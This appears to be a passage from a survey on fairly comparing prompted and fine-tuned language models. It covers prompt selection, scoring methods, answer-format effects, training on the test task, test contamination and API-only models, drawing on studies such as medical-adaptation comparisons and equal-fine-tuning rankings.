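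Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that people building a particular application judge models by their score with the best prompt, and that model developers who care about robustness use the average score across prompts. On one of their benchmarks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on average because they did poorly with many of the wordings. Most deployed fine-tuned models never receive such varied wordings, since software puts each question into the training template. Their average over other templates matters only if users will write their own prompts.

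Some studies report several of these figures. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, gives each model's maximum score, its average score and a score that combines the two. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) examines the worst wording, which matters when a single bad answer could do serious harm, and finds that this wording is hard to predict. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates the whole distribution of a model's scores over many prompts.

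When comparing what two models can do, it is usually fairest to use the best prompt for each. Researchers should choose these prompts on validation data, not on the test set. They should also try prompts other than the training template for the fine-tuned model, although it will often do best with that template.

### Twelve medical models and their base models

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, show how much the policy for choosing prompts can matter. Developers of medical models often report that domain-adaptive pretraining has improved a general model. To test this, Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two medical models that also take images as input, each against the exact general model it was trained from. Most of the study compares prompted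 models with and without domain-adaptive pretraining, rather than fine-tuned models with prompted ones, but the problem of choosing a fair prompt is the same.

They built prompt formats by varying the words that introduce the question and the answer, the capitalization, the separators, the line breaks, and the brackets around answer letters. For each dataset, they drew ten random formats, added one they had written by hand, and paired each format with ten sets of three solved examples, for 110 combinations. They tried each combination on up to 500 validation questions and chose the best one separately for the medical model and its base model. In the zero-shot tests, they searched only the formats.

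A medical model won on a dataset if a bootstrap over the test questions showed that it was significantly more accurate than its base model. The table shows the zero-shot results. Its last column shows the share of wins when both models used the prompt chosen for the medical model and any lead in accuracy counted as a win.

| Zero-shot comparisons (%) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins with the medical model's prompt and no significance test |
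|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 | 74.2 |
| Clinical notes | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| Medical images | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 | 62.5 |

The rise from 9.0% to 74.2% exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Without a significance test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. Even so, the medical models went from losing more often than they won to winning about three times as often as they lost.

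Jeong and colleagues compared Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama-2-70B, with the original model on 11 medical knowledge datasets. With three examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won on none of the datasets and lost on four. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on six (54.5%) and lost on none. The significance test was the same in both comparisons, so the change in results isolates the effect of the prompt.

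The prompts behind this reversal could look almost the same. For questions on clinical knowledge, the search chose these markers:

| | Before the question | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for Clinical-Camel-70B | `**Question**=` | `**Answer**=` |
| Chosen for Llama-2-70B | `### Question:` | `### Answer:` |

The instruction was identical, and both formats listed the options as (A) to (D). But the solved examples could also differ, so the reversal may not come from punctuation alone. Separating the two effects would require swapping the formats while keeping the examples fixed.

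The prompt search gave some base models an advantage. When a medical model came with a recommended format for such questions, Jeong and colleagues kept that format and searched only the ten sets of examples, but they searched all 110 combinations of format and examples for its base model. Even so, BioMistral-7B, whose format they fixed in this way, was the only medical model that won more often than it lost on medical knowledge both with and without examples. Nine of the 13 medical knowledge datasets also had only 11 to 33 validation questions, too few to pick the best of 110 prompts reliably. The bootstrap does not account for the role of chance in choosing a prompt, because it resamples the test questions and keeps the chosen prompt fixed.

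Neither problem accounts for the main result. The study supports the narrow conclusion that a prompt chosen for one model can make that model appear better than the other. It extends *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which covered seven language models and also found that most medical models did not consistently improve on their base models.

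### The same models after fine-tuning both sides

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned the medical model and its base model on each dataset's training examples. They used LoRA for the language models and tuned each model's settings separately. Both models then learned the template and answer format from the same data, so neither depended on a prompt that happened to suit it.

| After fine-tuning both models (%) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
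|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Medical images | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

After fine-tuning, the extra medical pretraining consistently helped on medical knowledge, but by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The change was most striking for BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which lost to its base model on 92.3% of the knowledge datasets when prompted with three examples, but won on three of four and tied on the other after fine-tuning. Its medical training had apparently given it useful knowledge that prompting did not bring out.

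The three-in-four figure leaves out the nine smallest knowledge datasets, which had only five training examples each, so the fine-tuned and prompted results do not cover the same questions. Full fine-tuning might also give different results from LoRA. Still, which of two models scores higher can depend on whether both are prompted or both are fine-tuned.

### Re-running a public leaderboard

Prompt choice can also change the ranking of models that haven't been fine-tuned for the test. Aali and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen3 4B, on seven HELM benchmarks. They compared HELM's usual prompt with four alternatives. One kept HELM's instruction in a more structured layout, and another added a request to reason step by step. The other two used automatic optimizers that also chose solved examples.

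Choosing the best of the five prompts for each model raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | HELM's prompt | Best of five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics: GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
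| MedCalc-Bench, medical calculations: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

Some of the new rankings are no more reliable than the old ones. Claude's final lead on MedCalc-Bench is 0.6 points, while each score's confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which slightly inflates all the results in the right-hand column. The closing of a 13-point gap is much better evidence than the change in order.

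Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason. The average score over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the structured layout, and 66.2% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. The optimizers added only another 0.1 points. o3-mini gained least, presumably because it already reasons before it answers. The comparison using HELM's prompt was therefore between a model that reasoned and models that mostly answered straight away.

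The essay-scoring study had a similar mismatch, because the fine-tuned Llama wrote a justification before its score and the prompted Llama did not. Giving both models the same chance to reason probably matters more than the exact wording of the instruction.

Optimizing a prompt can also lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, one optimizer that had only 35 validation questions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 64.7% to 56.5%. The original prompt should therefore always be one of the candidates.

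### When weights and prompts fit each other

Fine-tuning can change which prompt suits a model. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with their method, Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between training the weights and the prompts so that the two adapt to each other. On HoVer-hard, the claim-checking task, they tested the trained weights with three kinds of prompt.

| Accuracy on HoVer-hard (%) | Original prompt | Prompt optimized for the base model | Prompt developed during training |
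|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Trained weights | 11.6 | 17.9 | 21.2 |

The first two figures for the base model come from a separate evaluation with four answers per question instead of eight, so small differences in that row mean little. The two optimized prompts performed about equally well with the base model, but with the trained weights, the prompt optimized for the base model scored 17.9% and the prompt optimized alongside the weights scored 21.2%.

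That 3.3-point difference is about seven of the 221 test questions, so it is modest evidence by itself. Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Tiwari and colleagues updated the prompts every 48 training steps instead of every six, accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard and from 42.8% to 39.9% on predicting the outputs of programs. They attribute this to prompts becoming outdated as the weights change. But fewer updates also meant less optimization overall, which may explain some of the loss.

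The base model's prompt still worked far better with the trained weights than the original prompt did, so much of a prompt's quality carries over through training. But treating that prompt as neutral is a mistake. If a researcher optimizes a prompt on the untuned model and reuses it after fine-tuning, the measured effect of adaptation will probably be too small. It will probably be too large if the prompt is optimized on the fine-tuned model and reused on the untuned one. The remedy is to optimize prompts after training, separately for each set of weights and with the same budget. If that costs too much, testing both models with both prompts at least shows how much the choice of prompt affects the results.

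### Training on more than one template

A fine-tuned model depends less on a single template if it has been trained on several. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of training on several templates, using four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others with new kinds of task, using several templates for each. They scored answers mainly with Rouge-L, which measures how much of an answer's word sequence matches the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

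Training on one template per dataset left the smaller models very sensitive to wording. Training them on many templates, with only one in each batch, helped most reliably. This raised the score with the worst test template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B.

Putting every template for an example into the same batch worked less well. Training averages the weight changes computed from the items in a batch, and different templates pushed 57–64% of the weights in opposite directions. Two more complex methods, which explicitly reward a model for treating different wordings alike, mostly did no better than the simple schedule. Several multi-template methods also lowered the worst score of Llama-3.1-8B.

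No method came close to removing the gap between the best and worst templates, which remained at 40–57% of performance. These models were tested on tasks they had not been trained on, so a model fine-tuned and tested on a single task might vary less across templates.

The study also compared four-shot prompting with training. For Qwen3-8B, prompting averaged 0.660, compared with 0.634 after training on single templates and 0.673 after the best multi-template training. The choice of training templates could therefore change which method appeared better. For the other three models, prompting scored lower than even single-template training.

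Two templates can also have the same average score while the model gets different questions right, because a wording that helps with one question often hurts with another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example. Sadrieh developed two methods that resolve conflicting updates before changing the weights. In fully fine-tuned models, they nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

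Fine-tuning on a single template can still improve a model's answers to prompts worded differently. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce numbers that follow a stated probability distribution, using one template for all the training prompts. The study then tested them with prompts that added an irrelevant sentence, turned the request into a question, or restated it in the data format JSON. Every fine-tuned model did better with its worst wording than its base model did with its best. The smallest Qwen models were the most sensitive to wording, especially to the JSON version.

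These results support testing a fine-tuned model on its training template and on a few templates not used in training. The score on the training template applies to a system in which software controls the wording. If the model's lead disappears on the other templates, the lead depends on that control, and researchers should report this.

### Three ways to score an answer

The scoring method can also favour one model. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and an untuned model replies that both A and B are possible. A strict scoring program marks this as wrong, although the model may have assigned B a higher probability than any other letter. A model fine-tuned on thousands of one-letter answers will rarely give two answers.

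In free generation, the model's output is unrestricted, and a program searches it for the answer. Jeong and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it matched the right option, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation. If the output matched several options, they counted it as wrong, even if one was right. Free generation resembles ordinary use, but the score depends on both the model's ability to solve the problem and its ability to present the answer in a form the program can detect.

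Constrained decoding keeps the model's output in the required format. At each step, the software removes every token that would make the output invalid, and the model picks from the rest. For a multiple-choice question, only the answer letters remain. For structured output such as JSON, the software makes the model close brackets and quotation marks and put values where they belong, but the values can still be wrong.

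Probability-based scoring is the method that Mosbach and colleagues used to choose between Yes and No. The model writes nothing, and the software picks the most probable candidate answer $y$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{A, B, C, D\}} p_\theta(y \mid x, \phi)$$

where $x$ is the question and $\phi$ the rest of the prompt. If every answer is a single token, this gives the same result as constrained decoding that always takes the most probable letter. With longer answers the methods can differ, and the researcher must decide whether to adjust for length, since each additional token lowers the total probability. This method also requires access to the probabilities, which an API may not provide.

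Models can favour certain answers whatever the question. Sadrieh describes a correction called contextual calibration, which replaces the question with an empty input such as "N/A", measures which answers the model prefers, and adjusts for that preference. Fine-tuning can remove the same bias by teaching the model how common each answer is. In the sexism study discussed earlier, one fine-tuned Llama's whole gain came from a better cut-off, so a calibrated version of the untuned model is a useful extra baseline.

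Changing the scoring method greatly changed the results for some medical models. With free generation and no examples, BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to its base model on every clinical-note dataset, partly because it often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. With constrained decoding, it won on 50% of these datasets and lost on 37.5%. Across all the medical models, constrained decoding reduced zero-shot losses on medical knowledge from 34.8% to 14.6%, but raised wins only from 9.0% to 16.9%. Many of the apparent losses were therefore formatting failures, but removing them did not make the medical models clearly better than their base models.

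The best of the three methods depends on the comparison. Free generation is appropriate when the users' software will also reject badly formatted answers. Constrained or probability-based scoring is better for measuring a model's knowledge. But forcing an immediate answer removes the benefit of reasoning, so models that reason should be allowed to do so freely before giving a constrained final answer. Evaluators should use the same method for the untuned and fine-tuned models.

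### Separating the answer format from the task

An untuned model may score badly because it cannot do the task or because it presents its answers in the wrong format. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests needed to distinguish these causes. They gave six small models 14 Italian medical tasks, such as marking symptoms in a text, filling in forms and answering exam questions, and required all answers to be in JSON. They then tried adding constrained decoding, four solved examples, or both, and later fine-tuned the same models.

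| Average score | No help | Constrained decoding | Four examples | Both | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.0 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 24.2 | 25.2 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 59.0 |
| Average of all six models | 9.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 22.4 | 57.9 |

Ferrazzi and colleagues report average gains of 9.4 points from the examples, 3.8 from constrained decoding and 13.2 from both. Averaging their results for the six models gives the same combined gain, but 10.4 points from the examples alone and 4.8 from constrained decoding alone. The combined gain is therefore about 2 points less than the sum of the separate gains, which makes sense because examples also show the model the format.

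All three models without instruction tuning scored zero when tested without examples or constrained decoding. They scored zero even on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they failed to answer in the required format rather than that they lacked any relevant ability. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base gives an adaptation effect of 61.9 points over the base model without this help, but 36.4 points over the base model with examples and constrained decoding. The second figure is the better estimate of what fine-tuning adds to a usable system.

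For all six models, fine-tuning gained about 49 points over prompting without solved examples or constrained decoding, and about 35 over prompting with both. The 13-point difference reflects more than format, because solved examples also show what the task is. Constrained decoding alone comes closer to isolating the effect of syntax, but it can still leave unclear what belongs in each field.

Adding examples to a prompt can make the format of a model's answers worse, as happened on the exam questions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B answered 56.0% correctly without examples and only 44.4% with four. When Ferrazzi and colleagues kept the four examples and added constrained decoding, which guarantees a valid answer, accuracy rose to 59.2%. Fine-tuning reached 64.0%, which is 19.6 points above ordinary four-shot prompting but only 4.8 above the constrained version. Reporting only the ordinary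 four-shot result would have made the gain from fine-tuning look about four times as large.

The score gap that remains after removing format errors may still be specific to a dataset. For example, people who label medical texts follow rules about where a term begins and ends, and a model can lose points by marking one word too many. Ferrazzi and colleagues took one model from each family and compared its best fine-tuned version with the version that had not been fine-tuned, which used examples and constrained decoding. They tested both on six datasets that the fine-tuned version had not trained on.

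| Gain from training (points) | On the training tasks | On unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, with extra medical pretraining | 35.2 | 3.9 |

The gains on unseen datasets suggest that the models learned something general, but most of the improvement did not carry over. This comparison is rough because the unseen datasets covered only two of the five kinds of task. Still, it is reasonable to claim that fine-tuning made the models much better at these particular annotation tasks and somewhat better at medical language tasks in general.

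The study's headline comparison needs the same care. The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9, 9.2 points higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B with four examples, but the larger model was not fine-tuned and did not use constrained decoding. On the unseen datasets, Qwen3-32B scored 61.7 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.3.

Researchers can run a few checks that take little compute. They can count how many answers the scoring program fails to read, and rescore the untuned model with constrained decoding. They can also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples with the answers shuffled between questions. Shuffling keeps the correct format and the frequency of each answer but removes the link between questions and their answers. If this copy does almost as well as the properly trained model, fine-tuning has mostly taught the format.

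## Allowing for earlier training on the test task

A model's developer may already have trained it on the kind of task a researcher is testing. The model's prompted score then includes the effect of that training, which the researcher may not know about. Suppose two models would both score 80% after thorough training on a task. Model A's developer has already trained it on thousands of similar questions, so it scores 78% when prompted. Model O has had no such training and scores 60%. A researcher who fine-tunes O and only prompts A would find a 2-point lead for O, and might conclude that fine-tuning barely beats prompting, even though both models had been trained on the task.

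### Training on the task and training on the test questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining texts to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose the mix of pretraining data partly by checking which mixes led to good benchmark scores.

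Test-set contamination means that the training data contain the test questions themselves. A contaminated model may recall the answers, so its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. Training on the test task, by contrast, can teach a skill that carries over to new questions of the same type, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it malpractice. But such training makes a comparison misleading if one model has had much more of it than the other.

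A model can still be trained on the test task after the test questions are removed from its training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) searched its pretraining data for short sequences of text that also appeared in its main benchmarks, to filter out the overlap. Its models still did better when the pretraining data resembled the benchmarks' tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) checked about 6.07 million examples from 309 source tasks and found no exact duplicates of its test questions. Such a check is worth reporting, but it misses paraphrases and does not measure how much the examples train a model on the test's tasks.

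*Task Contamination* (2023) provided early evidence of the problem by testing 12 models on 16 datasets. A model was more likely to beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer if the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected. One caveat in the study is that newer datasets may be harder. Comparing dates also cannot show whether a model had seen the test questions or only similar ones.

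### Fifty-six models before and after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open-weight base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

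Newer models may do better simply because their developers used more computation. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute $C$ as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this measure, Llama 3 8B used almost as much compute as Llama 2 70B, because it trained on far more text. They then fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \delta N + r + \varepsilon$$

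where $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, $c_e$ is the level of (log) compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The important number is $\delta$, the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

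Next, they fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

The older models caught up because they gained much more from the same training. A small adaptation effect $O_F - O_P$ may therefore mean that the developer had already done most of the useful training, rather than that fine-tuning is a weak method.

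Several checks support the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU while leaving the older models' settings unchanged, and the difference stayed at about half a point. Moving the cut-off date by two months either way barely changed the result. The same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, which are closer to the models people usually prompt. Among these, the advantage of newer models fell from 6.3 points to almost nothing on MMLU and from 15.4 to under 3 on GSM8K.

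The evidence for complete equality is weaker on GSM8K than on MMLU. In a related analysis of what remained after fine-tuning, the standard error was 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K. Most of the original 19-point advantage on GSM8K disappeared, but with a standard error that large, a real advantage of up to about 6 points could still be compatible with the data.

### Two ways of recreating the gap

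If earlier training on the task explains the advantage of newer models, giving older models that training should produce a similar advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models for one pass over the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' lead over older ones. They then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, which reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This adjustment can therefore remove an advantage that is known to come from training on the task.

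For the other check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC, which contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, in MMLU's format. Both tests normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees the question without the answer options. If the question were "Which organ pumps blood?", the software would compare the probabilities the model gives to "the heart" and "the liver". In MMLU's format, the prompt lists the answers as A to D and the model picks a letter.

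| Size of the gap between newer and older models (points) | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column were statistically significant. The questions were the same in all three columns, so it is hard to attribute the change to newer models having memorized them. The opposite change, moving MMLU to the cloze format, shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than knowing more. This evidence is strongest for multiple choice, since the format of GSM8K was not changed in a similar way.

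Earlier training on the task can also mislead people choosing a model to fine-tune. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model scored at about chance level. After equal fine-tuning, all three families had similar accuracy for their compute. On MMLU, the adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the ranking of all 56.

### Ranking models after equal training

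In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal training also makes model rankings agree across benchmarks. They used LoRA to fine-tune 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. For each of the 1,464 combinations, they tried three learning rates and chose the checkpoint that performed best on validation data.

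They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

| | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | 0.52 | 76% |
| Prompting with five examples | 0.61 | about 80% |
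| After equal fine-tuning | 0.76 | 88% |

Agreement was higher after fine-tuning than with zero-shot prompting for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five examples in the prompt gave some of the same benefit, which is useful when fine-tuning is impossible.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks after fine-tuning comes from differences in model size, because larger models tend to do better on everything. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ordered more than a third of model pairs differently. A researcher choosing between two models of similar size should fine-tune both on the intended task instead of relying on another benchmark's ranking.

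The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the agreement somewhat. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning, and one whose original ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. But they also ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau of 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the agreement artificially.

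### Limits of equal fine-tuning

Equal fine-tuning measures a model's potential after training, not its performance as released. For someone who will use a model without training it, the developer's earlier training is a real advantage, and the released model's score is the relevant one. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format of the test. The result on GSM8K therefore means that other models could largely catch up with the same training, not that the newer models' original lead was an illusion. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend reporting both kinds of score.

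The adjustment also assumes that the added training is enough to make earlier differences unimportant. If one model has already seen a million relevant examples and both then get another hundred, the first will probably stay ahead. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that the training was sufficient there. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the same fine-tuned models on two harder benchmarks, where the adjustment worked less well. Newer models' advantage fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. MMLU Pro has ten answer options per question, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, the remaining advantage was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

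The adjustment also depends on the training settings. Fine-tuning at the standard learning rate lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 and four other newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a tenth of that rate for them. Keeping the standard rate would have made the adjustment unfair to the newer models.

The choice of training data can greatly affect a fine-tuned model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Many benchmarks have no training set, and an official one may not match the test. For example, the questions used to prepare models for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension.

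Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one labelled example. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format. Then the model answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This step uses the test questions but not their correct answers. To check for overfitting, they trained several models on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half.

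In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the fine-tuned versions the same preparation, the gap nearly disappeared. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a gap of 49.4 points on MATH500 shrank to 5.8. The Llama base model originally scored 0.6%, which suggests it mostly failed to produce a usable answer.

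Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The size of the change supports this, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the earlier scores came from other papers, which used their own prompts and settings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, kept its advantage after the preparation, so some fine-tuning does add more than familiarity.

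The method also has practical limits. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, one model trained without the labelled example answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the training rewarded only agreement with its own answers. The method is also unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can look very different from one another. In one test, it took 6.6 times as long as ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning on a large dataset. Like supervised fine-tuning, it can only be used by someone who is able to train the model.

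### New test questions

A researcher who cannot train one of the models cannot equalize their preparation, but can reduce the risk that a model has seen the test questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows why public questions are risky. Small models trained on nine of a public benchmark's ten parts scored well on those nine and much worse on the tenth. The study recommends test sets that are private or regularly updated.

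If questions have known dates, accuracy can also be compared between older and newer ones. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) does this with puzzles from a weekly series and finds no significant difference between those from before and after December 2024 ($p = 0.129$). This is mildly reassuring, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. The older and newer puzzles are also of the same kind, so training on similar puzzles would raise both scores.

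In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) build new questions from recent research papers every six months, use them once and then publish them. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. The models tested include some available only through an API, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. If a model scores much higher on public benchmarks than on these private questions, Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the public scores overestimate its ability.

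That interpretation is doubtful, because the private questions are a different kind of task from the public ones and may just be harder. The scoring is also a problem, because Liang and colleagues cut off answers after 50 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. On sentence ordering, Qwen3-14B scored only 5–6%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. If these questions have four options, as in the published example, random guessing would score 25%, so 5–6% looks more like a formatting failure than evidence of contamination. A better test would use new questions that match the old ones in format and difficulty.

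Even well-made new questions do not solve the problem of earlier training on the task. GPQA restricts access to its questions, and MuSR was a recent benchmark when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it. Newer models still had advantages of 1.4 and 1.5 points on these benchmarks, but the advantages almost disappeared after equal fine-tuning.

Another option, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, is to deliberately add some test questions to the training data and record which ones. Developers can then use these questions to measure how strongly the model's predictions change when it has memorized an item, which helps estimate what it would have scored without contamination. As few as ten known examples can be enough to calibrate a simple detector.

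The detectors work well only for heavy contamination. Wei and colleagues tested them on a model trained on some questions once and others up to 256 times. The AUC was at least 0.97 for questions included 64 or 256 times, but 0.52 to 0.56 for questions included once, barely better than guessing. Deleting suspicious questions can also bias the score if they are harder or easier than the rest. Outsiders cannot add questions to a developer's training data, so they cannot use this method on an API-only model.

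### Changed formats and disclosure

Changing a test's format can show whether a model's lead depends on familiarity with that format. A researcher might change the number of options, or ask for a short written answer instead of a letter. If the prompted model leads only in the common benchmark format, its lead probably comes from practice with that format. The fine-tuned model needs the same check. But changing the format cannot show whether a developer trained a model on the underlying skill, such as solving school mathematics problems.

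The remaining uncertainty does not always weaken a study's conclusion. Earlier training on the task usually raises the prompted API model's score, so if a fine-tuned open model still wins, that result still holds. If the fine-tuned model loses, the prompted model may have won because of its general ability, earlier training on the task or leaked test questions.

Researchers should report the release dates of the models and the test, what the developers have disclosed about training data, and any search for test questions in their own fine-tuning data. They should also avoid calling a prompted model untrained on the task. It would be more accurate to write, "We prompted this model with five examples and do not know whether its developer trained it on similar tasks or on these questions."

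## When a model can be reached only through an API

Researchers who compare a fine-tuned open-weight model with an API-only model depend on what the provider allows. If the provider does not offer fine-tuning, they cannot fill the fourth cell, $A_F$. The API may also omit token probabilities, fix some decoding settings or cost too much to run on a full test set, and the provider may withdraw the model. Researchers can work around most of these problems, but they can only estimate the result of the missing fine-tuning run, so that gap limits their conclusions most.

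### Missing token probabilities

Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, prompted 55 open-weight models on 11 tasks in Maltese and fine-tuned smaller models for comparison. They also prompted ChatGPT 4o, but on only four of the tasks. Six of the others were classification or multiple-choice tasks, which they scored using model probabilities that they could not get from ChatGPT 4o. The seventh, summarising EU legal documents, needed inputs too long for their quota. To limit costs, they used 100 test items for each of the four tasks they ran. One of those four had no training data, so ChatGPT 4o could be compared with a fine-tuned model on only three.

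| Task and measure (0 to 100) | mT5-Small, fine-tuned | ChatGPT 4o, prompted without examples | Test items for ChatGPT 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English, ChrF | 75.9 | 69.7 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Turning data into sentences, ChrF | 31.6 | 61.8 | 100 of 1,778 |
| Writing news headlines, Rouge-L | 28.1 | 26.6 | 100 of 3,811 |

ChrF measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the reference text. The fine-tuned model, with only 300 million parameters, did clearly better on translation, where it had a million training pairs. It did much worse on turning data into sentences, perhaps because its training texts for that task were noisy machine translations.

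The missing tasks may matter more than the small samples. ChatGPT 4o was not tested on the classification tasks, where prompting came closest to fine-tuning among the open models. The three remaining tasks may therefore make it look weaker against fine-tuned models than it would on the full benchmark.

Micallef and Borg could have avoided this gap by having every model write its answer as text. Probability-based scoring also helped the open models in a way that would be hard to reproduce through an API. On two tasks where a text can have several topics, the software counted the topics in the correct answer and took that many of the model's most probable topics, whereas a model that writes its own list has to work out how many to include.

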